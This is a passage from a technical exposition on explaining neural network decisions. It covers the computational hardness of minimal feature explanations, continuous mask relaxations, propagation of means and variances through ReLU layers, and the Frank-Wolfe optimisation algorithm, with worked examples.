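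The hard networks in this proof take only binary inputs, and each free feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the free features take values between 0 and 1, the score is no longer always 0 or 1, and the proof does not apply as it stands. The proof is also about sets of features, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to optimise a continuous mask.

Approximation is hard for implicants too, where δ = 1. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, cite a 2001 theorem by Umans that, for circuits of size s, finding an implicant within a factor s^(1−ε) of the smallest is as hard as the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) studies a standard version of the counterfactual problem, which asks for a small change to the input that alters the output. It shows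 that for simple networks with discrete inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves even an exponentially large approximation factor unless P = NP.

### Trees, linear models and additive networks

Kozachinskiy proved that approximating the smallest explanation is hard even for decision trees, although counting is easy for them. The proof above fails for trees because a tree's satisfiability is easy to decide by looking for a leaf with output 1. Kozachinskiy starts instead from a puzzle in which every clause lists k variables and is satisfied if exactly one of them is true. For a suitable k, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies every clause from those where no assignment satisfies more than half of the clauses.

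Kozachinskiy's tree reads some random bits, uses them to pick a clause, and tests only that clause. The probability of output 1 then reflects how many clauses an assignment satisfies. This probability differs only slightly between the two kinds of puzzle, so he runs many independent copies of the tree in sequence and compares the share of ones with a threshold. Finally, he attaches the long AND to every leaf with output 0. Running the copies in sequence makes the tree slightly larger than any polynomial. The theorem therefore needs a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no algorithm solves SAT in this slightly more than polynomial time.

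However, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives polynomial-time algorithms for trees with a bounded "split number", which measures how many features a subtree shares with the rest of the tree.

For linear models, the efficient algorithm of Subercaseaux and colleagues relaxes the probability instead of the size. Given a target δ and a tolerance ε, it picks a random threshold between δ − ε and δ + ε and looks for the smallest set of features that meets it. A random threshold is unlikely to fall so close to a candidate set's probability that sampling cannot determine which is larger. The candidates are the sets of the most important features, and a binary search finds the right size. The running time grows almost linearly with d, but the constants are large. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe 500 features with ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure as already computationally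 demanding, and their formula then requires over a hundred million samples per search step.

Allowing a small probability that the decision changes can make the explanation much smaller. For example, in a linear model with 1,000 binary features, the first feature has weight 1,000, each of the others has weight 1, and the output is 1 if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. On the all-ones input, the smallest implicant contains the first feature and any 250 others. Yet fixing the first feature alone preserves the decision with probability above 0.999999, because about 500 of the others will be 1 by chance.

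Restricting the network can also help. In a neural additive model, each feature passes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. For such models, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can find the size of a minimum explanation. This puts the problem in an easier class than Σ₂ᵖ, where it lies for general ReLU networks.

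### How much the worst case matters

Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in the worst case. But they think the theorem suggests that anything beyond a heuristic needs further restrictions on the problem.

The hard classifiers are very different from trained ones. In the example, the AND switches on for only one pattern out of 2^19,602, so it would almost never be on during training.

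The proof also has little bearing on inputs of realistic size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With δ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, a classifier with that many features can encode a formula of only 24 variables, few enough for a computer to try all 17 million assignments. Choosing the shortest AND that works raises the limit to about 42 variables, which is still easy for a SAT solver. For α = 0.1, even the ten-variable formula requires about 3 × 10²¹ features. Other constructions may need fewer features, but this one shows how the difficulty grows without settling whether hard cases occur at the size of a photograph.

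Experiments on trained models are more encouraging. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) examined binarised networks, whose weights take only two values, trained to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits. Prime explanations contained 19 to 30 pixels on average, depending on the pair. Allowing the decision to fail 1% of the time reduced this to 9 to 13 pixels, but the computation took roughly 60 to 700 times as long. For decision trees, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) found precise explanations of seven features, give or take two, for most of the inputs tested.

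Neither method guarantees a size close to the smallest. This hardly matters for short explanations, because a set of ten features can be at most ten times as large as the smallest, and a few hundred samples are enough to check whether it keeps the decision. The theorem matters more when a heuristic returns thousands of features, because the user then can't tell whether a much smaller explanation exists.

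### A guarantee for typical inputs

Blanc and colleagues obtained a guarantee by relaxing the requirements. Their algorithm works for any classifier of d bits and only needs to query it. Let A(f) be the size of the minimum explanation, averaged over uniformly random inputs. For at least a share 1 − η of inputs, the algorithm returns a (1 − ε)-relevant set whose size is polynomial in A(f), 1/ε and 1/η. It may fail on the rest. The size bound does not contain d, but it uses the classifier's average rather than the size of the smallest explanation for the given input. The running time is polynomial in d, A(f), 1/ε and 1/η.

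The classifier from the hardness proof shows why this doesn't contradict the theorem. In the ten-variable example, a random input almost certainly has a 0 in the long AND. With probability 92%, it also has at least one 0 among the seven copies of each variable. Fixing 11 features, a 0 for each variable and one in the AND, then forces the decision. The average A(Φ) is below 12, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The hard question concerns only the all-ones input, one of 2^19,672 inputs, where the algorithm is allowed to fail.

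In a decision tree, the features tested on the path from the root to a leaf form an implicant, which explains the decision for any input that follows that path. A tree that imitates a complicated classifier may be far too large to build, but explaining one input requires only one path. The algorithm chooses the features on this path using *noise sensitivity*, the probability that the output changes when each bit of a random input is redrawn with probability p. At each step, it estimates how much fixing each feature would reduce the noise sensitivity on average, then fixes the feature with the largest reduction at its value in x. After a set number of steps, it tests by sampling whether the resulting set keeps the decision often enough.

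Anchors also adds features greedily, picking whichever one most increases the probability of keeping the decision. This goes wrong when the output is the XOR of two bits among many. Fixing either bit alone leaves the probability at one half, as does fixing an irrelevant bit, so the method may add all the irrelevant features first. Noise sensitivity distinguishes the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones. With p = 0.1, the XOR changes with probability 0.095, and fixing one of its two bits lowers this to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant bit has no effect.

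The proof that the path is short relies on a theorem by Smyth, which implies that a function with small implicants on average is close to a shallow decision tree. The resulting bound on the size of the sets is polynomial, but multiplying out its parts shows that it grows with the sixth power of A(f) and the thirtieth power of 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, the second factor is 10³⁰, more than the number of features in any real input. The sets may be much smaller in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

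A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes binary features and takes typical inputs to be uniformly random. A uniformly random image is noise. Real photographs make up a vanishingly small share of all possible images, so the algorithm could fail on every one of them and still satisfy the guarantee. Blanc and colleagues call these assumptions the main limitation of their work. They do not think the assumptions are necessary, and trace them to the analysis of the tree-learning method they build on.

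### Averaging over a data set

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) obtained a different positive result in *Unifying Formal Explanations* by looking for a single set of features S for all inputs. They fix the features in S at their values in a random input x, redraw the rest, and compute the probability that the decision stays the same, averaged over all x. Unlike the probability for a single input, this average never falls when features are added to S. For (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3, the three-bit function from the first section, fixing the third bit lowers the probability at the input (1,1,1) but raises the average over all eight inputs from 0.53 to 0.81.

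The average is also supermodular, so adding a feature to a larger set raises it at least as much as adding the feature to a smaller set inside it. Bassan and colleagues use this to approximate the smallest such set within a constant factor, even for neural networks, if the inputs come from a fixed data set. They prove that no constant-factor approximation is achievable for explanations of a single decision, even under very simple assumptions.

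The result for data sets has a practical difficulty, because the free features must be redrawn from recorded inputs that agree with x on S. In a data set of images, fixing a few pixels may leave only x itself, and the decision then stays the same simply because there is no other input to compare.

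## Replacing the set of features by a continuous mask

Macdonald and colleagues proposed two heuristics, neither of which has a guarantee. To choose among the exponentially many sets of features, they replaced the set with a mask whose entries can change gradually. They approximated the distortion with a formula that they evaluate in one pass through the network.

### From a set to a mask

A mask s has one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. An entry of 1 keeps the feature at its true value, an entry of 0 replaces it with a random value, and an entry in between blends the two:

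y = s·x + (1 − s)·n

The multiplication is feature by feature, and n is a random input. Macdonald and colleagues drew n from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data, and this choice affects which features come out as relevant. If s is 1 on a set S and 0 elsewhere, y is the partly randomised input from the first section, so every set corresponds to a mask. The distortion is still D(s) = E[(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²], and the rate becomes the sum of the entries of s, ‖s‖₁.

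For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.9 and its random replacement has mean 0.1 and variance 0.04, then a mask entry of ½ gives a blended pixel with mean 0.5 and variance 0.01.

A mask entry of ½ averages a feature with its random replacement. If the feature is 1 and the replacement is a fair coin flip, the result is either ½ or 1, whereas keeping the feature half of the time would sometimes give 0. A mask of ½ everywhere turns a photograph into a faint copy of the whole picture under weakened noise, which no set of features would produce. The advantage of a continuous mask is that the distortion varies continuously with s, so we can use its gradient to decide which entries to raise. The gradient doesn't exist at the kinks of a ReLU network, but these are rare enough to ignore, as people also do when training networks.

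### Penalising the rate or capping it

Macdonald and colleagues put both goals into one formula, the penalised form:

minimise D(s) + λ‖s‖₁ over all s with entries in [0,1]

Here λ > 0 is the price of one unit of rate. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* uses the constrained form instead:

minimise D(s) subject to ‖s‖₁ ≤ k, with entries in [0,1]

The masks allowed in the constrained form make up the k-sparse polytope.

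In the penalised form, the user learns the size of the explanation only after solving the problem. Suppose that an input has 100 features, all equal to 1, that the "random" values are 0, and that the score is c times the average feature. A mask with rate r then has distortion c²(1 − r/100)². With λ = 0.01, the best rate is 50 if c = 1 but 0 (an empty mask) if c = ½, even though the two networks differ only in the scale of their scores.

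The scale matters in practice because Macdonald and colleagues explained the raw class score, before softmax converts it into a probability, and raw scores have no fixed range. They chose λ by a grid search on one image from each data set, settling on 0.5 for the MNIST digits and 0.05 for STL-10, a collection of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. If the distortion is defined without their factor of ½, these values become 1 and 0.1.

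The penalised form also cannot reach some rates. For example, if the score is the square of the average feature, a mask with rate 100u has distortion D = (1 − u²)². The best mask is empty when λ is slightly above 0.0109 and has a rate of about 82 when λ is slightly below it. No value of λ makes a rate of 50 optimal, whereas the constrained form with k = 50 gives exactly that rate, with distortion 0.56.

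*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* avoids minimising the rate under a limit on the distortion, the other option from the first section, because the set of masks that satisfy such a limit is generally not convex.

The constrained form controls the sum of the entries, which is a convex substitute for the number of features with a positive entry. Since no entry exceeds 1, a mask with rate k has at least k positive entries, but it may have as many as d.

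### A convex feasible set with a non-convex objective

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The 0/1 masks with at most one 1 do not form a convex set, because the midpoint between (1,0) and (0,1) is (½,½), which is not a 0/1 mask. The k-sparse polytope includes all such intermediate points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between any two of its points. When the feasible set and the objective are both convex, every local minimum is a global one.

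The relaxation makes the feasible set convex, but the distortion depends on the network and is generally not convex for a deep one. The distortion for the squared average, for example, is not convex. It is 1 for the empty mask and 0 for the full one, so convexity would require it to be at most 0.5 halfway between them, but it is 0.56 there. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) notes that the penalised form is also generally not convex and that its solution may not be unique.

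A solver can find only a stationary point, where no feasible direction decreases the objective to first order. Macdonald and colleagues used projected gradient descent, and the later work uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, but both have this limitation. A stationary point can be very poor. For the squared average, the gradient at the empty mask is zero, so the empty mask is stationary even though no mask has a higher distortion.

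A solver can also get stuck at a local minimum. Consider a score with two features, where both equal 1 in the input and the random values are again 0:

Φ(y) = max(y1, y2/2)

A ReLU network can compute this maximum, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). With k = 1, the mask (1,0) gives the full score of 1 and no distortion, while (0,1) gives a score of ½ and a distortion of 0.25. As long as the second feature determines the maximum, raising the first entry slightly has no effect, and lowering the second entry reduces the score. A solver that starts where the second feature dominates therefore ends at (0,1) and selects the less useful feature. If it starts with equal entries, it selects the first feature. Macdonald and colleagues started with every entry at 0.2.

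Every set of k features is also a mask with rate k, so the lowest distortion of any mask is at most that of the best set. If a solver found this global minimum and it was 0.1, we would know that no set of k features has a distortion below 0.1. But if 0.1 is only the value at a stationary point, some set might have no distortion, or every set might have a distortion above 0.5. Some network verifiers obtain proofs from convex relaxations that replace the network with convex bounds, whereas the mask relaxation leaves the network unchanged.

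### What rounding a mask can lose

Even a perfect solver may return a mask that corresponds to no good set. Take four features that are all 1 in the input, again with random values of 0, so that y = s. Let the score be

Φ(y) = min(1, 2·min(y1, y2, y3, y4))

A ReLU network can compute this too, because min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). On inputs of 0 and 1, the score is the AND of the four features. On continuous masks, the score reaches its full value once every entry is at least ½.

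| Limit k | Best mask | Its distortion | Lowest distortion of a set of k features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (¼,¼,¼,¼) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | (½,½,½,½) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | for example (¾,¾,¾,¾) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (1,1,1,1) | 0 | 0 |

At k = 2, the relaxed problem has a perfect solution, yet every set of two features scores 0.

The mask (½,½,½,½) can be rounded to a set in several ways, but each lowers the score or selects too many features. Keeping the two largest entries means choosing two features arbitrarily, and the score falls from 1 to 0. Keeping every entry of at least ½ preserves the score but selects four features, twice the limit. Keeping each feature with probability ½ selects two on average, but selects all four, which a score of 1 requires, with probability only 1/16.

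The example also works with random values in place of zeros. If the random values are fair coin flips, a mask entry of ½ gives either ½ or 1. Either is enough for the full score, so the distortion is still zero. Fixing only two features gives a score of 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise, so the distortion is 0.75.

The gap can be much larger. With 1,000 features and a factor of 100 in place of 2, a mask with 0.01 everywhere has rate 10 and no distortion, while the only implicant is the full set of 1,000 features. In both examples, the gap arises because the score reaches its maximum before the features are at full strength. A network that recognises a faint picture as readily as a clear one has the same property.

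The loss comes from blending, because a blended input may lie far from every input that a set can produce, and so no set is guaranteed to do as well as the mask. If s_i were instead the probability of keeping feature i, the distortion of a mask would be an average over sets. At least one of these sets would do as well as the mask, although it might contain more than k features.

The hardness theorem from the last section implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always solve the relaxed problem and round the result to a set of nearly the smallest size. For some networks, either the solver or the rounding must fail. Rounding losses occur in constructed examples and have also appeared in networks that play the board game Connect Four.

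Unless every entry of a mask is already 0 or 1, one has to round the mask to get a set of features. The distortion of the mask is then a poor predictor of the distortion of the rounded set, which one has to measure separately.

### Splitting the distortion into bias and variance

To optimise a mask, a solver needs the distortion and its gradient at every step. Macdonald and colleagues split the distortion into two parts:

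D(s) = (Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)])² + Var[Φ(y)]

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average score lies from the original one. The second is the variance of the score. Suppose the original score is 0.9 and the partly random input scores 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average is then 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is also 0.04, and the distortion is their sum, 0.08.

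The distortion therefore depends on only two numbers, the mean and the variance of the network's output. At the input, both are easy to calculate:

E[y_i] = s_i x_i + (1 − s_i) E[n_i]

Var[y_i] = (1 − s_i)² Var[n_i]

The difficulty is to work out what the layers of the network do to them.

### Passing a mean and a variance through each layer

Macdonald and colleagues used assumed density filtering, a method from Bayesian statistics. They took the rules for neural networks from *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018), which used them to attach uncertainties to a network's predictions. The method treats the values entering each layer as Gaussian and calculates the mean and variance of the layer's output. It then replaces the output distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which becomes the input to the next layer.

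The weighted sums in a layer pose no problem, because if the inputs z are jointly Gaussian with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, then Wz + b is also Gaussian, with mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with their average, is also a weighted sum. Macdonald and colleagues replaced max pooling, which is not a weighted sum, with average pooling in their network for photographs and retrained the network.

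The ReLU turns a Gaussian into something else, since it maps all negative values to 0. Let μ be the mean of its input, σ the standard deviation and η = μ/σ. Let f be the density of the standard normal distribution and F its cumulative distribution function, the probability of a value below a given point. The output then has

mean m = μF(η) + σf(η)

variance v = (μ² + σ²)F(η) + μσf(η) − m²

For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, F(0) = ½ and f(0) = 0.399, so the output has mean 0.40 and variance ½ − 0.399², or 0.34. Gast and Roth's paper has μ where the variance formula needs μ². Macdonald and colleagues give the correct formula, but they use σ for the variance in one rule and for the standard deviation in another.

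The mean of 0.40 and variance of 0.34 are exact for a Gaussian input. The error comes from treating the output as Gaussian. The true output is 0 half the time and never negative, whereas a Gaussian with this mean and variance is negative about a quarter of the time.

Applying a second ReLU directly to the output of the first changes nothing, because none of the values are negative. The true mean and variance therefore remain 0.40 and 0.34, but assumed density filtering gives 0.48 and 0.22. The method is usually more accurate in real networks, because each neuron sums many values, and by the central limit theorem such sums tend to be closer to Gaussian.

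Applying the rules layer by layer gives an explicit formula for the distortion as a function of the mask. Standard software can differentiate this formula automatically to give the solver its gradient.

### Handling correlations between neurons

The formula above treats each neuron separately, but neurons in the same layer share inputs, and their values are usually correlated. The full covariance matrix for n neurons has n² entries. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, that is about 23 billion entries for the input alone. Macdonald and colleagues tried two approximations.

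The *diagonal* version ignores correlations and keeps one variance per neuron. It computes the variance of a weighted sum by adding the individual variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. The result can be badly wrong. Suppose two neurons compute the same ReLU output, with variance 0.34, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but the diagonal version gives it a variance of 0.68. If the next layer adds the two outputs instead, the true variance is 1.36 and the diagonal version again gives 0.68.

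The *low-rank* version keeps some of the correlations. It approximates the covariance matrix of the input as QQᵀ, where Q has only r columns. Macdonald and colleagues used r = 30, so Q has about 4.5 million entries for a colour photograph. For the covariance after a ReLU, they used

covariance ≈ NΣN

where N is a diagonal matrix with the values F(η), each of which is the probability that a neuron is active. Each layer then only has to update the factor, replacing Q with NWQ, and the full covariance appears only at the output. This formula sacrifices some accuracy for individual neurons. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, it gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.34.

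Macdonald and colleagues used an approximation because they believed that the covariance between two ReLU outputs had no closed form. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, have since derived an infinite series that gives this covariance to any precision for Gaussian inputs. The first term of their series is the approximation NΣN. For the neuron with mean 0 and variance 1, the first two terms give an output variance of 0.33. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ½, the largest error they found was 0.02 with one term and less than 0.0004 with four.

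Wright and colleagues also compared their method with sampling on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They added random Gaussian noise to test images and ran 75,000 noisy copies through the network in each of 200 experiments. For the ten class scores, the average ratio between the sampled and calculated means was within 0.1% of 1, and the average ratio between the variances was within 1% of 1. An older method for propagating moments gave average variance ratios between 1.38 and 1.73. These results show that treating the activations as Gaussian can work well on a trained network. They do not validate the two versions from 2019, which handle correlations much more crudely. The improved method tracks all pairs of neurons, so the computation it requires grows at least with the square of the number of neurons, and Wright and colleagues describe scaling as a significant challenge.

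### Formula or sampling

The alternative is to draw many random inputs n, run each blended input through the network and average the squared changes in the score. This method does not assume that the activations are Gaussian, and its estimate approaches the true distortion as the number of samples grows.

Macdonald and colleagues warned that sampling might be infeasible, depending on the number of features and the distribution. The number of features is a weak reason, since the sample size for scores between 0 and 1 doesn't depend on it, as with δ-relevant sets. The stronger reason is that a solver needs a new estimate at every step. With 220 samples per step, 2,000 steps take 440,000 runs of the network for a single explanation. When Gast and Roth tested a network that estimates motion in video, the ordinary version processed 106 frames per second, the version with assumed density filtering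 processed 38, and a method that averaged 30 random runs processed 3. One pass of assumed density filtering therefore takes about as long as three ordinary runs.

However, a solver may not need an accurate estimate at every step. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* estimates the distortion by simple sampling and optimises the mask with stochastic gradient descent, which tolerates noisy gradients because the noise partly averages out over many steps. This also works when the random values are not Gaussian or when the model has no layers that one can analyse. Sampling gives noisy gradients of the true distortion, while the alternative is to use noise-free gradients of an approximate one. More steps or samples can reduce the noise, but not the error in the approximation.

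A different choice of distribution would not remove this error either. Assumed density filtering would need no replacement step if every ReLU layer mapped a family of distributions, described by a fixed number of parameters, into itself. In *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions*, Macdonald and Wäldchen (2021) proved that the only such families are those for layers with a single neuron, those whose distributions each have finitely many possible values and so amount to samples, and those whose parameters behave too wildly to compute with. The proof uses ReLU layers to bend a distribution onto a chain of line segments. The chain can have more segments, each with its own length, than the family has parameters, so the parameters cannot describe all the results. Macdonald and Wäldchen note that the approximation has no guaranteed accuracy after several layers.

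More recently, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach beyond means and covariances to higher-order statistics, which capture how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. The paper compared it with sampling, for the same amount of arithmetic, on fully connected ReLU networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. The squared error of the best versions was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling. The method's error shrinks as layers get wider, but tracking more statistics can make the estimate worse in narrow networks.

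These findings apply to the mean output of random networks with standard Gaussian inputs. Wu and colleagues stress that their methods have good guarantees only for random weights. They suspect this is why the methods did slightly worse than ordinary gradient descent at training a small network. VGG-16, the photograph classifier that Macdonald and colleagues explained, is deeper than any network in these tests and has trained weights. The accuracy of assumed density filtering on such a network has to be measured.

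The formula's accuracy also depends on the mask. When every entry is 1, nothing is random and the formula gives the exact distortion of 0. As the rate falls, more of the input becomes random and the approximations have more effect, so the estimate is likely to be least reliable for the sparse masks that people want as explanations. A user can optimise with the formula and then check the final mask, or the set obtained by rounding it, with a few hundred random samples, since this check is needed only once.

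## Solving for the mask with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm

Moving the mask a little against the gradient of the distortion can lower the distortion, but it can also push entries outside the range from 0 to 1 or raise their sum above the limit k. Projected gradient descent corrects this after each step by moving the mask to the nearest point of the k-sparse polytope. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, never leaves the feasible set and so needs no projection. They meant it for convex problems, but it also works as a local method when the objective is not convex, as long as the feasible set is. Jan Macdonald, Mathieu Besançon and Sebastian Pokutta used it this way in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*.

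### The steps of the algorithm

The gradient ∇D(s) gives the rate at which the distortion changes as each feature's mask entry grows. A negative rate means that keeping more of the feature lowers the distortion. One step from the current mask s goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradient ∇D(s).
2. Call the linear minimisation oracle, which returns the corner v of the polytope with the smallest value of ∇D(s)·v.
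3. Compute the Frank-Wolfe gap, ∇D(s)·(s − v), and stop if it is below a threshold.
4. Otherwise move the mask part of the way to the corner, to s + θ(v − s), with a step size θ between 0 and 1.

Since the polytope is convex, the new mask is in it too.

The corners of the k-sparse polytope are the 0/1 masks with at most k ones. For a corner v, ∇D(s)·v is the sum of the gradient entries of the features that v selects. The oracle therefore selects the features with the k most negative entries, or all the features with negative entries if there are fewer than k. For d features, this takes time proportional to d log k.

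The basic step size is θ = 1/√(t+1), where t counts the steps from 1, so the first three steps are 0.71, 0.58 and 0.5. Steps this long can raise the distortion, because the gradient describes the distortion accurately only near s. For masks with a single limit k, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta therefore halved the step until the distortion fell, and applied each halving to all later steps too. They stopped when the gap fell below 10⁻⁷, or after 2,000 steps.

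### Two steps with four features

Suppose there are four features, k = 2, the mask starts empty, and the solver uses the basic step size.

| Step | Gradient | Corner | Gap | Step size | New mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, −1, −2, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.71 | (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, −2, −0.5, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.94 | 0.58 | (0.88, 0.58, 0.30, 0) |

In the first step, features 1 and 3 have the most negative gradients, and the mask moves 71% of the way to the corner that keeps both. Keeping feature 2 would also lower the distortion, but a corner can keep only two features. Once features 1 and 3 are partly kept, the gradient changes, and feature 2 has the most negative entry. The second step therefore raises feature 2 from 0 to 0.58 and lowers feature 3 from 0.71 to 0.30. The oracle never selects feature 4, because keeping it would raise the distortion.

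The final mask is a weighted average of the sets {1,2} (weight 0.58), {1,3} (0.30) and the initial empty set (0.12). But because of the blending, the mask's distortion is not the weighted average of the sets' distortions.

If the oracle never selects feature 3 again, its entry falls to 0.15 and then 0.08 in the next two steps but never reaches 0. Masks from the plain algorithm can therefore keep small nonzero entries for features selected only in early steps.

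### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The distortion is not a convex function of the mask. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that without convexity, the gap is a local property that is in general unrelated to the distance to the global minimum. If the distortion were convex, the gap would bound the remaining error, so a gap of 0.01 would mean that no mask in the polytope has a distortion more than 0.01 lower.

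The gap can still show that the solver has reached a stationary point. Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, proved that the smallest gap found in the first t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, up to a constant factor. Projected gradient methods already had a similar guarantee, for a slightly different measure of stationarity. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023) has a simpler argument for a fixed step size. It assumes that the objective is smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. If R is the largest distance between two points of the feasible set, then one step gives

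D(s + θ(v − s)) ≤ D(s) − θ · gap + θ²LR²/2

The second term on the right is the decrease that the linear approximation promises, and the third is the most by which the approximation can be wrong. Over T steps, the total decrease cannot exceed h, the difference between the starting distortion and the lowest possible one. Adding up T steps of size 1/√T therefore gives

average gap ≤ (h + LR²/2) / √T

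The smallest gap is at most the average, so the same bound applies to it. In the k-sparse polytope, the two points furthest apart select k features each and have none in common, so R² = 2k as long as k is at most half of d. The bound is then (h + kL)/√T.

Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps, and no better rate is possible in general. If h + kL is 1, for example, 2,000 steps guarantee a gap of 0.022, and guaranteeing a gap of 10⁻⁷ would take 10¹⁴ steps. The experiments used a far stricter threshold than the theorem can guarantee within the step limit. The theorem also applies to the best mask of the run, but the algorithm returns the last one.

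### ReLU networks are not smooth

A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, so the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at each kink. A solver can ignore the kinks in practice, but the theorem applies only if the gradient changes gradually everywhere.

Averaging over random inputs smooths the kinks. In the formula from the last section, a ReLU whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ has a mean output with slope F(μ/σ) with respect to μ, and this slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope changes at a rate of up to 0.4/σ, so the rise is abrupt when σ is small. For σ = 0.01, the rate reaches 40. A neuron has a small σ when the mask keeps nearly all the features that feed into it. The theorem may therefore hold for the approximate distortion with a constant L far too large for the bound to be useful. A distortion estimated from a fixed number of random samples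 still has kinks.

Recent work drops the smoothness assumption but aims for a weaker goal, because without smoothness no efficient algorithm can in general find a point where the gradient is small. Buzaglo and Kornowski (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, instead compute the gap from an average of gradients at points within a small distance r of the current one. Their projection-free method brings this gap below ε using a number of gradients proportional to 1/(rε³), and they prove that no method of the usual kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) shows that problems without constraints require this many gradients even if each one is exact, so estimating the gradients by sampling doesn't worsen the rate.

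Buzaglo and Kornowski's method makes many oracle calls for each gradient. Halving ε takes 8 times as many gradients and 32 times as many oracle calls. The extra calls would be acceptable for masks, because each call takes very little computation. But Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta used a different algorithm, so the method's guarantee does not apply to their masks.

### A gap of zero can be a bad answer

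The gap is zero at every local minimum, but it can also be zero at a maximum. For example, if the algorithm minimizes the squared average from the last section starting from the empty mask, it stops immediately at that mask, which is the worst possible one.

The score max(y1, y2/2), also from the last section, has a poor local minimum at the mask (0,1) when k = 1. The oracle returns (0,1) itself there, so the gap is 0. Running more steps doesn't help, but running the solver from several starting points might.

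### Away steps and lazy steps

*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* also tests several variants of the algorithm. The away-step variant can reduce the weight left on corners chosen in early steps. It stores every corner that makes up the current mask, together with its weight, and can move away from a stored corner as well as towards a new one. At each step, it takes the move with the larger predicted decrease in the objective.

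Suppose that after the two steps above, the gradient is (−1, −1, 2, 0). The predicted decrease is 1.14 for a full step towards (1,1,0,0) and 1.86 for moving away from (1,0,1,0). The away step can remove all the weight of (1,0,1,0) and redistribute it to the other two corners in proportion to their weights. The mask becomes (0.82, 0.82, 0, 0), which removes feature 3. Feature 1 also decreases slightly because the discarded corner contained it.

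Each stored corner has up to k ones, so memory use and bookkeeping grow with k. This affected the running times on MNIST. The away-step variant took the fewest steps and was fastest at small rates, but the plain and lazy variants were slightly faster at higher rates. For non-convex objectives, away steps do not improve the worst-case convergence rate, and *Avoiding bad steps in Frank Wolfe variants* (2020) lists 1/√t both with and without away steps.

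The lazy variant makes fewer oracle calls. It stores the corners that the oracle has returned and reuses one if moving toward it would make enough progress. Otherwise, it calls the oracle. This takes extra memory and helps only if the oracle is slow. For the k-sparse polytope, the oracle only has to find the k smallest numbers in a list, which takes far less time than computing a gradient through the network, and lazy steps don't reduce the number of gradients computed. A fourth variant combines lazy and away steps.

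### From a single rate to an ordering

A mask computed for k = 100 has low distortion at rate 100, but its ranking of features may do badly at rate 50 or 300. This matters in the relevance-ordering test, which fixes features in order of claimed relevance, randomises the rest, and records how fast the original score returns. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta tried two ways of covering all rates.

The simpler method is to solve the problem separately for several limits k and average the masks. A feature that appears in the masks for nearly all limits gets a high average, and one that appears only when k is large gets a low one. The experiments on colour photographs used 15 limits from 2,000 to 50,000, out of 150,528 values. The average ranks the features but is no longer a sparse mask, and computing it takes 15 runs of the solver.

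Averaging works if each larger mask mostly adds features to the smaller ones, as they observed on their images. Otherwise it can fail. For example, if the best single feature is A and the best pair is {B, C}, averaging the masks for k = 1 and k = 2 gives all three features a score of ½, so they can't be ranked.

The second way is to search for the ordering directly. A permutation matrix P represents an ordering of d features. It has a single 1 in every row and column, and a 1 in row i and column j means that feature i has place j. If p_k is the vector of k ones followed by zeros, then P·p_k is the 0/1 mask that keeps the first k features. The task is to minimise the average distortion over all rates:

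minimise 1/(d−1) · Σ D(P·p_k), summed over k = 1, …, d−1

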